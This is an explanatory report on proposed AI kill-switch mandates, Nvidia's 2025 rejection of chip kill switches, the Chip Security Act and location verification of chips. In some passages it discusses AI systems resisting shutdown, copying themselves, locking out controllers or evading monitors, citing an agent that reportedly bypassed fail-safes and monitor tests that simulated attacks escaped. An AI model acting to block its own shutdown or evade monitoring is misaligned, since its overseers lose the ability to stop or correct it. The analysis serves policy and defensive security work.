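# Mandated AI kill switches as a security and sabotage vulnerability

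## What is an AI kill switch, and how could it be turned against its users?

An AI kill switch, or shutdown capability, is any technical means of stopping an AI system or the hardware it runs on. Kill switches are common on factory floors, where, as The Indian Express (2026) explains, they halt machinery after an accident or when an operation goes wrong. Operators of AI systems already have some ways to shut them down. In 2026, legislators took up the idea of a mandate, meaning a legal duty to build and keep a shutdown capability. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would impose this duty on the largest developers. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told an expert panel in September to consider the idea. The British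 government rejected a kill-switch amendment to its cyber security bill, as TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports.

Supporters of a mandate want someone to be able to stop an AI system if it ever acts against its operators' wishes or a criminal uses it for a large attack. Critics answer that the same switch could also stop useful systems. If hospitals, payment networks or power companies come to depend on AI, a person who seizes the switch could disable many of them at once without breaking into any of them. The strength of this objection depends on what the switch acts on and who can access it.

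### Service, data centre and chip

Most people use an advanced model as a hosted service, which runs on servers controlled by its developer or a cloud company. The user's computer only sends requests and displays the replies. To stop the model, the operator stops answering requests or revokes the credentials that users and programs log in with. This control can be very precise. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft division, lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent (a program in which a model carries out tasks by itself) or, in an emergency, an entire company account.

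A data centre's operator can also stop an AI system by cutting the power or the network connection. This is cruder than shutting off the service because it stops every other job in the building too. It is also harder than it sounds. Large AI systems run across many machines and often several sites, so, as Axios puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." The sites also have backup systems designed to keep work going through an outage. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, nonetheless judge a shutdown relatively straightforward so long as the AI stays in data centres. They are unsure that anyone could shut it down once copies have spread widely across personal computers.

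At the lowest level, designers could build a kill switch into the specialised chips that run AI models. Each chip could contain a circuit that disables it on command, or it could need a permission that expires and stop working unless the permission is renewed. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed such an "operating license" in 2024. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would put thousands of independent "security blocks" into each chip, so that an attacker who defeated a few of them would gain little. None of this is close to general use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that enforcement built into hardware would take 18 months to four years to research and develop, and that it would take a further four years to get enough such chips into service.

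The levels differ most in their reach. A command to a hosted service affects one company's customers, and a command to a data centre affects whoever rents machines there. A command to chips could affect every processor of a given design, in any country, even if its owner has never dealt with an AI developer.

### The objection as an argument

Set out step by step, the objection runs:

1. A mandate makes the shutdown mechanism universal, permanent and publicly known.
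2. Whoever controls the mechanism can deny service on a large scale.
3. Some attacker will gain control of it.
4. Therefore the mandate can create the harm that legislators meant it to prevent.

Security researchers made this argument well before anyone applied it to AI. Britain was planning to replace its 47 million gas and electricity meters with smart meters that suppliers could turn off remotely. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's blog post *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), suppliers wanted this function so that they could move customers who did not pay onto prepayment tariffs without having to get a court order. In the paper that the post announced, which has the same title, Anderson and Fuloria called the remote switch a significant new cyber-vulnerability. Until then, an enemy who wanted to black out a country had to attack power stations or transmission lines, which utilities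 defended better and better. With a switch in every home, Anderson and Fuloria argued, the enemy could instead attack the metering system's commands, software upgrades and cryptographic keys.

AI kill switches could also be turned against their users. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (July 2026) argues that a mandated switch would create new dangers to critical infrastructure without solving the problem its supporters worry about. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, objected to kill switches in its own products in 2025. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), who favour governing AI through its hardware, also warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that malicious actors, or AI systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended, could manipulate a remote disabling mechanism,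 in some cases causing large financial losses or endangering human safety. They think such mechanisms may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

A statutory duty to have a kill switch is public and lasts until a legislature repeals it, but it doesn't necessarily mean that every developer would use the same one. A statute can require developers to be able to stop their own models and let each build its own shutdown method. A thief who stole one company's credentials could then use them only against that company's models. A rule requiring the same circuit in every advanced chip would create a shared mechanism, and the Center for a New American Security has suggested that countries coordinate to put its proposed mechanism into all cutting-edge AI chips.

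A kill switch shared by several AI providers is a single point of failure, a component whose compromise or breakdown disables everything that depends on it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten providers each run a separate switch and that an attacker has a 1% chance per year of capturing any given one. If the switches are independent, the chance that at least one is captured in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or a little under 10%, and the chance that all ten are captured is 0.01¹⁰, which is negligible. If the providers instead share one switch with the same 1% chance of capture, a capture is less likely in any given year, but it disables all ten. The expected number of providers lost per year is 0.1 in both cases, but with a shared switch, customers of a disabled provider can't move to another of the ten. Real cases lie somewhere in between, because separate switches often share software and a shared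 switch may be better protected.

Denial of service "on a large scale" also requires that people depend on the service and have no substitute at hand. Nobody can show that an attacker is certain to gain control, but a realistic chance is enough to support the conclusion, which is only that a mandate can create the harm. The argument does not establish that a mandate would do more harm than good. Judging how realistic the chance is requires following an order along its route.

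### Where an attacker could interfere

Four kinds of attacker matter. Outside hackers must find a way in, while insiders, such as engineers or officials, already have some legitimate access. A hostile state can use both hackers and insiders, has more money and patience, and may also control networks or suppliers. An AI system may itself interfere, either because someone instructed it to or because a shutdown would stop it from achieving a goal. These categories can overlap. For example, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, raised the possibility in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that a state that had broken into systems critical to food and water supplies might lose control of its own AI agent and accidentally cause an outage. Ansari, who sorts adversaries into commercial, non-state and nation-state, argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident,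 as nuclear inspections do, rather than to provide absolute protection.

A shutdown begins when a person or monitoring program concludes that a system has become dangerous. An attacker can influence that decision by tampering with the evidence, without touching the switch. A hacker could plant signs of a runaway model, an insider could raise or suppress an alarm, and a hostile state could stage an incident so alarming that the defenders shut down their own systems. Under OpenAI's procedure, as Axios describes it, responders must pause the activity after an alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The rule guards against hesitation, but it also lets an attacker force a pause by producing a convincing alarm and keeping the responders busy for half an hour.

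An AI system would more likely try to escape notice, so that nobody makes the decision to shut it down at all. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. Half of the attacks escaped the monitors in all ten trials, and only eight were caught in all ten. Anthropic designed these attacks to be hard, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary misbehaviour, but they do show that a working switch is no use against conduct that nobody has seen. It is also unclear who should make the decision. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left this dangerously unclear. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the same question within a single firm, where the software vendor or the customer's head of IT might claim the authority. An attacker can exploit that confusion either to trigger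 a shutdown or to prevent one.

The decision then becomes an order stating what to stop and how far. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that under the House bill, the Department of Homeland Security would give the order and a private company would carry it out, so the order must pass between organisations. A hacker in control of an official's mailbox could forge one. An insider, possibly placed or recruited by a state, could widen it from one account to the whole service between drafting and sending. An AI agent that handles an office's correspondence could withhold or reword it. Even a genuine order can stop more than its text covers. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two models. The company could not verify its users'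 nationality, and the result was in effect a global shutdown.

The recipient then authenticates the order, which means checking that it is genuine. People may do this by calling a known telephone number, while machines usually check a digital signature. The authority signs with a private key, a secret number, and the recipient checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot make them. The check proves only that the signer had the private key, so the recipient cannot distinguish an order forged with a stolen key from a real one. A hacker has to steal the key, but an insider may be one of the people who guard it, and a state can bribe or threaten that person. An AI system with access to the authority's computers could misuse any credentials it found there. One remedy is threshold authorisation, which requires several independent key-holders to sign.

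Attackers also have reason to steal the chip's own key. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify extraction of this key as the main security issue for chips that report their location, because whoever holds it can falsify the report. If chips confirmed shutdowns the same way, a thief could report that a chip had stopped while it was still running. An attacker could also prevent a shutdown by replacing the authority's public key in the machines, which would then reject every genuine order.

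Once the operator has accepted the order, the shutdown command has to reach the machines, perhaps thousands of them in several countries. A hacker could flood the network with traffic, an insider could quietly remove some machines from the list of recipients, and a state could cut cables or filter traffic at its borders. The Washington Examiner piece opens with an AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers, a scene the piece treats as science fiction. Interference with delivery normally blocks a shutdown, but it causes one where chips need regular permission to run.

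The last step is execution, when the machines stop. A hacker who gets into the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device's hardware, could make the device ignore the shutdown command. An insider could sign the altered firmware so that it passes as legitimate, and a state could tamper with chips in the factory or in transit. Someone able to push an update to every chip can also stop them all without sending a shutdown command, so the safety of the switch depends on the safety of the update system. An AI system might copy itself to other machines before the command took effect. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that failed to respond to a "kill switch", bypassed several fail-safes and stopped only after manual intervention. The brief account doesn't make clear whether the agent was avoiding shutdown or the mechanism was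 just poor.

The harm from a malicious shutdown depends largely on how long recovery takes. Mondaq, which publishes lawyers' commentary, gives the example of an accountancy practice whose AI agent takes on new clients. The firm might tolerate a few days without the agent, but weeks or months could be disastrous. A capable attacker would also try to block a restart. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, told Axios he worried that adversaries could turn off the lights and also disable backup systems to prevent a timely recovery. The command to restart would probably use the same channel and keys as the command to stop. If an attacker has captured the kill switch, the operator can't trust that channel or those keys until investigators know how the attacker got in.

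### Malicious triggering and blocked shutdown

Attacks on this chain lead to one of two opposite failures. In malicious triggering, someone uses the shutdown mechanism without the right to do so, or for a purpose it was not meant for. In blocked shutdown, an attack or fault stops a legitimate order from taking effect. Designers can prevent both to some extent by guarding keys better, which helps against forged and sabotaged orders. But they must also choose what happens when the control signal disappears, and in that choice preventing one failure conflicts with preventing the other.

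A system that fails closed stops working when it loses its control signal, while one that fails open keeps running. A chip that needs a fresh signed permission every day fails closed, so an AI system cannot keep it running by cutting the network connection, but anybody who can cut the connection for long enough can stop the chip without a key. A chip that runs until it receives a stop command fails open. Cutting its connection does not harm its users, but it lets a runaway AI system keep running by blocking the command.

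Waiting periods involve a similar choice. *Delay Makes a Difference* (2013), a study of attackers who disconnect smart meters remotely, proposes a delay between the command and its effect as a defence, giving the utility a chance to notice a problem and cancel. The same delay in an AI kill switch would give a system that was copying itself to other machines more time to do so.

Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to sort incoming scans by urgency and check prescriptions for dangerous combinations. If someone fraudulently suspends the hospital's account, staff read the scans in order of arrival and pharmacists check the prescriptions by hand. A hospital that has practised this works more slowly but perhaps loses little else. If the attacker stops the provider's entire service, every hospital that relies on it is affected at once, and they all turn to the same few alternative providers.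 If the attacker disables a widely used type of chip, those providers may stop as well.

Now suppose that an intruder has altered the model so that it approves harmful prescriptions. The provider orders a shutdown, but the shutdown fails. In this case, the harm comes from the model continuing to run, and a hospital that has stopped double-checking prescriptions may not find out until patients fall ill.

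Finally, suppose that the link carrying the control signal breaks without an attack. If the model fails closed, the hospital loses an unaltered model because of a broken cable. If it fails open, the hospital keeps the unaltered model, but it would have kept an altered one too. A lost signal looks the same whatever the cause, so no fixed setting can be right in every case. The hospital can make failing closed less disruptive, and much easier to accept, by practising a fallback. Mondaq advises businesses to plan for a second AI provider, a return to older technology or a manual workaround, and Barnett and colleagues call for fail-safes in complex systems such as power grids and stock markets.

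Critics often say both that a kill switch would fail against a rogue AI and that it would be dangerous in the wrong hands; The Indian Express reports both complaints. Both can be true, because a rogue system might spread to new machines or lock its operators out, while a hospital with an ordinary account can do neither. The switch could therefore work reliably against users nobody wanted to stop and still be unreliable against the AI that legislators required it for. This difference is greatest if the AI has already escaped into ordinary computers, and much smaller if it is still confined to data centres.

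### What a mandate adds

Much of this exposure exists without any mandate, because operators of hosted models can already cut off users on a large scale. An attacker who takes over the right administrator's account can use the same functions. Operators also have the legal right to cut off users. Anthropic's standard terms, as quoted by Mondaq, let the company suspend a customer if the law prohibits the service and disclaim liability for the resulting losses. Hosting the model in the customer's own country doesn't prevent a shutdown, because the operator can connect to the data centre from abroad. The June order against Anthropic took effect worldwide with no kill-switch law in force.

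A mandate changes who may use a shutdown function and whether the operator may remove it. An operator that keeps one voluntarily can redesign it after a break-in, or remove it for a customer to whom an outage would be worse than the risk the function guards against. A mandate rules out removal and may slow a redesign. If it also lets a public authority order a shutdown, it enlarges the attack surface (the points at which an attacker could try to enter, misuse or disrupt a system), because attackers can also target officials, their accounts and their keys. Attackers would learn what to look for from a published technical standard, but it would also let outside experts find the flaws first.

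Supporters see a benefit in the same change. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who introduced the House bill with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, argues that in June the government had to improvise with a trade instrument that had no defined risk thresholds and no options between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world". A law that provided for narrower measures could make legitimate orders less destructive, which reasonably addresses worries about clumsy officials. It would do little to protect against someone who stole access to the kill switch, because they would choose whichever measure did the most damage.

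A chip mandate, by contrast, would create a power that nobody now holds in dependable form. Barnett and colleagues give controls built into hardware their lowest rating for technological readiness, which is for interventions without even functional prototypes. The Center for a New American Security says that versions of its licensing technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them. The mandate would put this power inside equipment that belongs to someone else, and any part of it fixed in the silicon would stay there for the life of the device. Mondaq observes that a switch in equipment on a customer's premises also needs some form of remote access. In many cases, there would have been no such access to steal until the law required it.

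## Why did Nvidia reject kill switches in 2025?

In August 2025 Nvidia publicly refused to build kill switches into its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train and run most advanced AI models. Neither existing law nor the bill then before Congress required kill switches. Nvidia was responding to an idea a congressman had raised three months earlier for stopping smuggled chips from starting up, and to the Chinese government's accusation, made only days before, that Nvidia's chips could already be shut down remotely.

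### Smuggled chips and a block on starting them

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both restricted which AI chips Nvidia may sell to China, but smugglers evaded the rules. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the New York Times found vendors openly selling restricted H100 chips at a market in Shenzhen, and a Financial Times investigation concluded that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. According to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May 2025 that there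 was "no evidence" of smuggling to China.

Nvidia also said that it could not track its products after selling them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, enforces export controls. Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, another think tank, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that the bureau had no idea which exported chips to investigate first.

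The lawmaker in that report was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. He wanted Congress to order two sets of rules. One would make chipmakers confirm that exported chips were where their licences allowed. The other would require a kill switch that fails closed, preventing a chip from starting up without a proper licence. Foster said the tracking technology was readily available and much of it was already in Nvidia's chips, and the independent technical experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Reuters noted that blocking start-up would be harder, though Foster thought it was time to start discussing it with the manufacturers.

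The legislation made only the tracking half a firm requirement. The Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dates from 8 May 2025, and U.S. Congress records show that the House version, H.R. 3447, was introduced on 15 May. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the House bill would have required chipmakers to include technology for verifying a chip's location before they exported it. The summary in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* also lists a duty to report tampering or diversion and an instruction to assess and develop further security mechanisms. The bill did not order a start-up block, though those further mechanisms might later have included one.

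Both sponsors of the later AI Kill Switch Act backed the bill. Ted Lieu was one of the eight lawmakers who introduced it in the House, and Nathaniel Moran joined as a cosponsor.

In July 2025, before the Chinese accusation, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, TechNet and other industry bodies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee asking it to reconsider tracking requirements that they called "burdensome". They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation, and warned that the measure could cost too much and still miss its goals. In the passages that Transformer quotes, the associations object to the cost and the unproven technology but do not mention sabotage.

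The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, replied that the associations wanted proof that tracking worked at global scale before anyone could require it, while opposing the deployment that would supply the proof. The group also quoted Nvidia's description of location checks in software as "technically feasible to develop". Grunewald's colleagues estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million to roll out. They also allowed for 100 to 500 additional servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. These estimates come from people who favour the policy, and Nvidia would know its own costs better, but they would have to be far too low for the expense to matter to a company of Nvidia's size.

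The White House sided with supporters that month, at least in principle, when its AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification on advanced chips. Meanwhile, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a looser replacement text dated 15 July, would have accepted periodic inspections or certifications by a US-headquartered company instead of an electronic check. A company could have complied that way without adding anything to the chip.

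### China's accusation

The Chinese complaint concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia sells for data centres in China. The US government had banned its export, then lifted the ban shortly before the dispute. In late July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor security risks" in the chip, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*.

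The regulator gave little evidence. In a statement that the security technologist Bruce Schneier quoted on his blog (*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025), it said that US AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. It did not name the experts or publish a circuit diagram, test result or captured signal with the accusation. Schneier gave no opinion of his own on the claim. A reader of the blog quoted Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who was sceptical that Nvidia had deliberately built in a backdoor and pointed to the lack of detail.

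Other readers considered how such a function could work. One observed that a GPU does not normally handle its computer's network connection, so it is hard to see how a remote command would reach it. In a server farm that blocked outside connections, a remote-management function would either do nothing or disable the chip. Another, writing mainly about military users, argued that they would keep their machines off outside networks anyway. The maker would then have to design the chip to stop unless it received a "stay alive" signal, which any competent owner would notice. A third suggested that anyone who took the claim seriously could grind down a sample of chips layer by layer and look for circuits that should not be there. These are blog comments, some of them pseudonymous, and carry no authority beyond their reasoning, but they do suggest that China could have checked its own claim, at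 some expense, before making it.

There was more evidence for the claim about location than for the one about shutdown. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and helps to fund Transformer's publisher, says Nvidia's documentation shows that the processors already contain the encryption key that location tracking would need. Foster had told Reuters much the same in May. The regulator may have taken American remarks about what the chips could be made to do and presented them as findings about what the chips already did. This is a guess, but it would explain why the unnamed experts were American and specialised in AI rather than in hardware security. It would not explain the claim about shutdown, because Reuters had described Foster's start-up block in May as something that engineers would still have to work out.

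### What Nvidia argued

Nvidia answered on 5 August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies Reber as a former US government cybersecurity official. He denied that Nvidia's chips had kill switches or backdoors and argued that they never should. The second point was of more interest to Congress than to Beijing, though HotHardware read the post as addressed to both.

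Reber begins by listing uses of Nvidia's GPUs, including CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar tracking, city traffic management, self-driving cars, supercomputers and casino machines. Putting kill switches in chips like these, he writes, would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". This argument is purely about the security risk that someone could trigger the switches maliciously. The list gives a fair idea of how far the damage could spread if every GPU had the same switch. But it covers much more than the advanced AI chips under export control that Foster targeted, and Reber does not explain how a hacker would gain control of the switch. Sastry, Heim and colleagues had raised the same worry the year before.

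Reber also objects that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Security engineers try to layer safeguards so that no one flaw can bring a system down, a principle called defence in depth. A circuit designed to shut the system down on one command goes against that principle, whoever is meant to send it. How much this matters depends on whether one stolen key could stop every chip Nvidia had sold, and Reber takes for granted that it could.

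Reber also says a hardwired switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The permanence is a security problem because Nvidia can't patch a circuit. He compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving. This comparison is about ownership, because the dealer didn't steal the remote control and thinks he has the right to use it. Reber could make the same complaint about a switch that no hacker could break into.

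Some supporters of chip controls had pointed to mobile phones, which their owners can locate or wipe remotely. Reber replies that these are optional software features under the user's control. He does not object to software that diagnoses faults or monitors performance if the customer knows about it and consents. His distinction is reasonable, but it also shows why the two sides disagreed so strongly. The owner of a lost phone wants to find it, whereas a smuggler would switch off any optional feature that could reveal where the chips are, so an export control has to work against the wishes of the person holding the chip. Foster's start-up block could not work without overriding the user in this way, which is what Reber objects to most.

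Reber is less careful to distinguish secret controls from publicly mandated ones. He describes the proposals as controls that could disable GPUs without the user's knowledge and consent, and says there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. But a switch required by an act of Congress would hardly be secret, whether or not buyers consented to it, so he needs his other arguments to oppose a public mandate.

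One of those is an appeal to precedent. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary computer processors that could let one program read data belonging to another. Reber recalls that governments and industry worked together quickly to remove the danger, and says companies are legally expected to fix vulnerabilities, "not create them". The comparison is imperfect because Spectre and Meltdown were mistakes, while a kill switch would be a deliberate function with some kind of lock on it, and the question is how good the lock can be. But the episode also supports Reber's case in a way he doesn't mention, because leading chip designers had overlooked those flaws for years in products that experts worldwide were free to examine. They might just as easily overlook a flaw in the circuit that guards a kill switch. Reber draws a similar lesson from the Clipper chip, an American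 encryption chip of 1993 with built-in government access.

His last argument is that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology" and harm the country's economic and security interests. This commercial argument depends on the others, because foreign customers would lose trust largely out of fear that someone might use the switch against them. Opponents of the Chip Security Act made the same argument against tracking alone, which they thought could drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Transformer reported this argument but added that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. Foreign buyers therefore had no comparable alternative in 2025, and any shift away from U.S. chips would have been slow.

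### What Nvidia stood to lose

China brought Nvidia $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13% of its sales. The company had just regained permission to sell the H20 there when the regulator summoned it. A Chinese data-centre operator who believed the accusation would have had good reason not to buy, so Nvidia needed to deny it as strongly as it could. A denial limited to the H20 would have left open whether the next chip might have a switch. Reber's promise that no Nvidia chip would ever have one reassured Chinese customers and also opposed Foster's proposal.

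This doesn't make the security arguments wrong, but it does help explain why the post treats every possible design as equally bad, and why Nvidia was slow to separate kill switches from location checks. Transformer points out that neither the Chip Security Act nor the usual method of checking a chip's location, which times its replies to a distant server, requires a kill switch. But in Transformer's reading, kill switches and location checks posed the same problem for Nvidia, because either could make foreign customers distrust its products.

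The summons lends some support to Nvidia's worry, since Beijing was accusing the company of building tracking when American politicians had only discussed it. But it is poor evidence of how an ordinary customer in a friendly country would react, because Beijing had its own reasons to discourage purchases. China was trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips, and Chinese firms reportedly planned to triple their AI chip production in the following year.

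### Nvidia accepts tracking

Nvidia softened its position on location tracking during 2026. By March it had developed software that could give operators a rough idea of where their Blackwell chips were, although it still opposed a legal requirement, according to 3DTested's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*. That same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association described the tracking mandates in the Chip Security Act as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

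Nvidia may have been saying something different in private. Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that company representatives who worked with him on the technical questions had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He conceded that the representatives never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. His account fits the company's earlier statement that software checks were feasible to develop, and fits its later actions even better.

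On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its location technology, Fleet Intelligence. The companies are "neoclouds", newer firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, and the technology can track where processors are so that the US government can audit them, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard, called the company's new openness to export limits a notable shift.

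Neither report describes the software as able to stop a chip, so Nvidia has not reversed its refusal to build kill switches. But it has given up part of its reasoning. In 2025 Reber contrasted hardware controls with software that was optional and controlled by the user. A foreign neocloud will know it is running Fleet Intelligence, but it can't decline the software if it wants to remain a customer on Nvidia's terms.

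By then the company had less to protect in China. It had told investors to expect no revenue from the country and had stopped selling its H200 chips there under licence. Sales of less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October, compared with an average of more than $4 billion a quarter in the year before the dispute. Nvidia was also under heavy pressure in Washington, where Huang was about to face questions from three congressional committees after media reports had linked him to a suspected Chinese spy, an allegation that Beijing called unfounded. It is hard to say whether shrinking Chinese sales or the risk of refusing with hearings ahead counted for more in Nvidia's concession.

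### The Chip Security Act in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill on 26 March 2026, ten months after its introduction and a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, and the committee's own announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), gives no figures. But the congressional action list reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* shows a recorded vote of 42 to 0. A voice vote produces no tally, so the official record is the better guide.

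The committee approved a substitute text, which kept the flexibility of the 2025 draft. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) mentions on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. The office estimated the government's costs at $12 million up to 2031, mostly for ten additional staff. That estimate does not settle the industry's complaint about expense, because it excludes what exporters would spend on the mechanisms. The office left this spending out because conditions attached to an export licence are not "mandates" under the law that governs its estimates.

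After the committee vote, the bill did not advance on its own. In mid-June, WTFVote's *Chip Security Act* entry still listed the 42–0 vote as the latest action. Supporters had turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 15 July 2026, the Office of Senator Jim Banks republished *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a press report that cited several unnamed sources as saying the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders put forward together. The Senate had not adopted the amendment, and it had not begun debating the defence bill because Democrats had voted against doing so the day before.

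Some later accounts treated inclusion as settled, but the legislative history doesn't support this. On 11 November The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version "already includes" all three measures. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) had compared a defence bill passed by the full House with a Senate text that had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. On 13 November Newsroom America described the Chip Security Act as still under consideration for inclusion. On 23 November, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), the export ban, another part of the package, was in a proposed Senate amendment, and the House-passed bill had nothing comparable. The Korea Times probably mistook the pending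 amendment for part of the bill.

Eastland reports, again from unnamed people familiar with the talks, that House and Senate leaders agreed in the first days of December to attach all three bills to the final defence package. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang. The bills had changed little in the negotiations. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It was not law as of 4 December, because the negotiators had yet to release the final package and both chambers still had to vote on it.

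## Does checking a chip's location require a way to shut it down?

The usual way to check a chip's location, timing its replies to a distant server, does not require a way to shut the chip down. The chip keeps running whatever the result. Critics of the Chip Security Act fear that a law ordering such checks would let officials order a kill switch later, and that hackers could attack the checking system itself.

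### Timing a signed reply

The method relies on two facts: a modern data-centre GPU holds a secret key of its own, and no signal travels faster than light. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an exchange between the chip and "landmark" servers, whose positions are known. It works like this:

1. The landmark server generates a random number, called a challenge, notes the time and sends the number to the chip.
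2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The server notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature with the chip's public key to confirm the chip's identity. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and routers and the signing itself take time. If signing always takes at least 2 milliseconds, the server can subtract that time and lower the limit to 800 km. A very cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, in case a smuggler has a radio or laser link faster than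 fibre. This raises the limit for a 10-millisecond round trip to 1,500 km.

Even a limit this loose can be useful. Erich Grunewald, explaining the method to Transformer, gave the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. If a landmark in neighbouring Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther still. Ruling out a closer country requires a faster reply. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive the reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule China out. Using several landmarks narrows the location further, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

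### What the timing cannot show

Someone who controls the chip's host computer can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so they can make the chip look farther away but not nearer. A 20-millisecond delay makes it look up to 2,000 km farther away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore takes a fast reply to show that a GPU is near the landmark, but does not take a slow reply to show that it is elsewhere.

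A smuggler gains nothing by delaying a chip's reply, because the chip then fails to prove that it is in the approved place. The smuggler could also disconnect the chip so that it sends no reply. A failed check therefore shows only that a chip has stopped proving it is outside China, and someone has to find out whether the cause is smuggling, a broken cable, a machine under repair or something else. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest using timing as a continuous first check, followed by an in-person or video inspection when something looks wrong. They also warn that timing gives limited information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

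A stolen key would defeat the check. Suppose a smuggler extracts the private key from a chip, copies it to an ordinary computer in Malaysia and ships the chip to China. The computer answers every challenge with a valid signature, and it answers quickly enough because it is nearby. Without the key, the smuggler would have to forward each challenge to China and wait for the answer, and the delay would reveal the chip's distance. A key taken from one chip hides only that chip, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to repeat the extraction 10,000 times. The manufacturer's own key, which certifies the keys in the chips, would be far more valuable, because a thief could use it to certify replacement keys for any number of smuggled chips.

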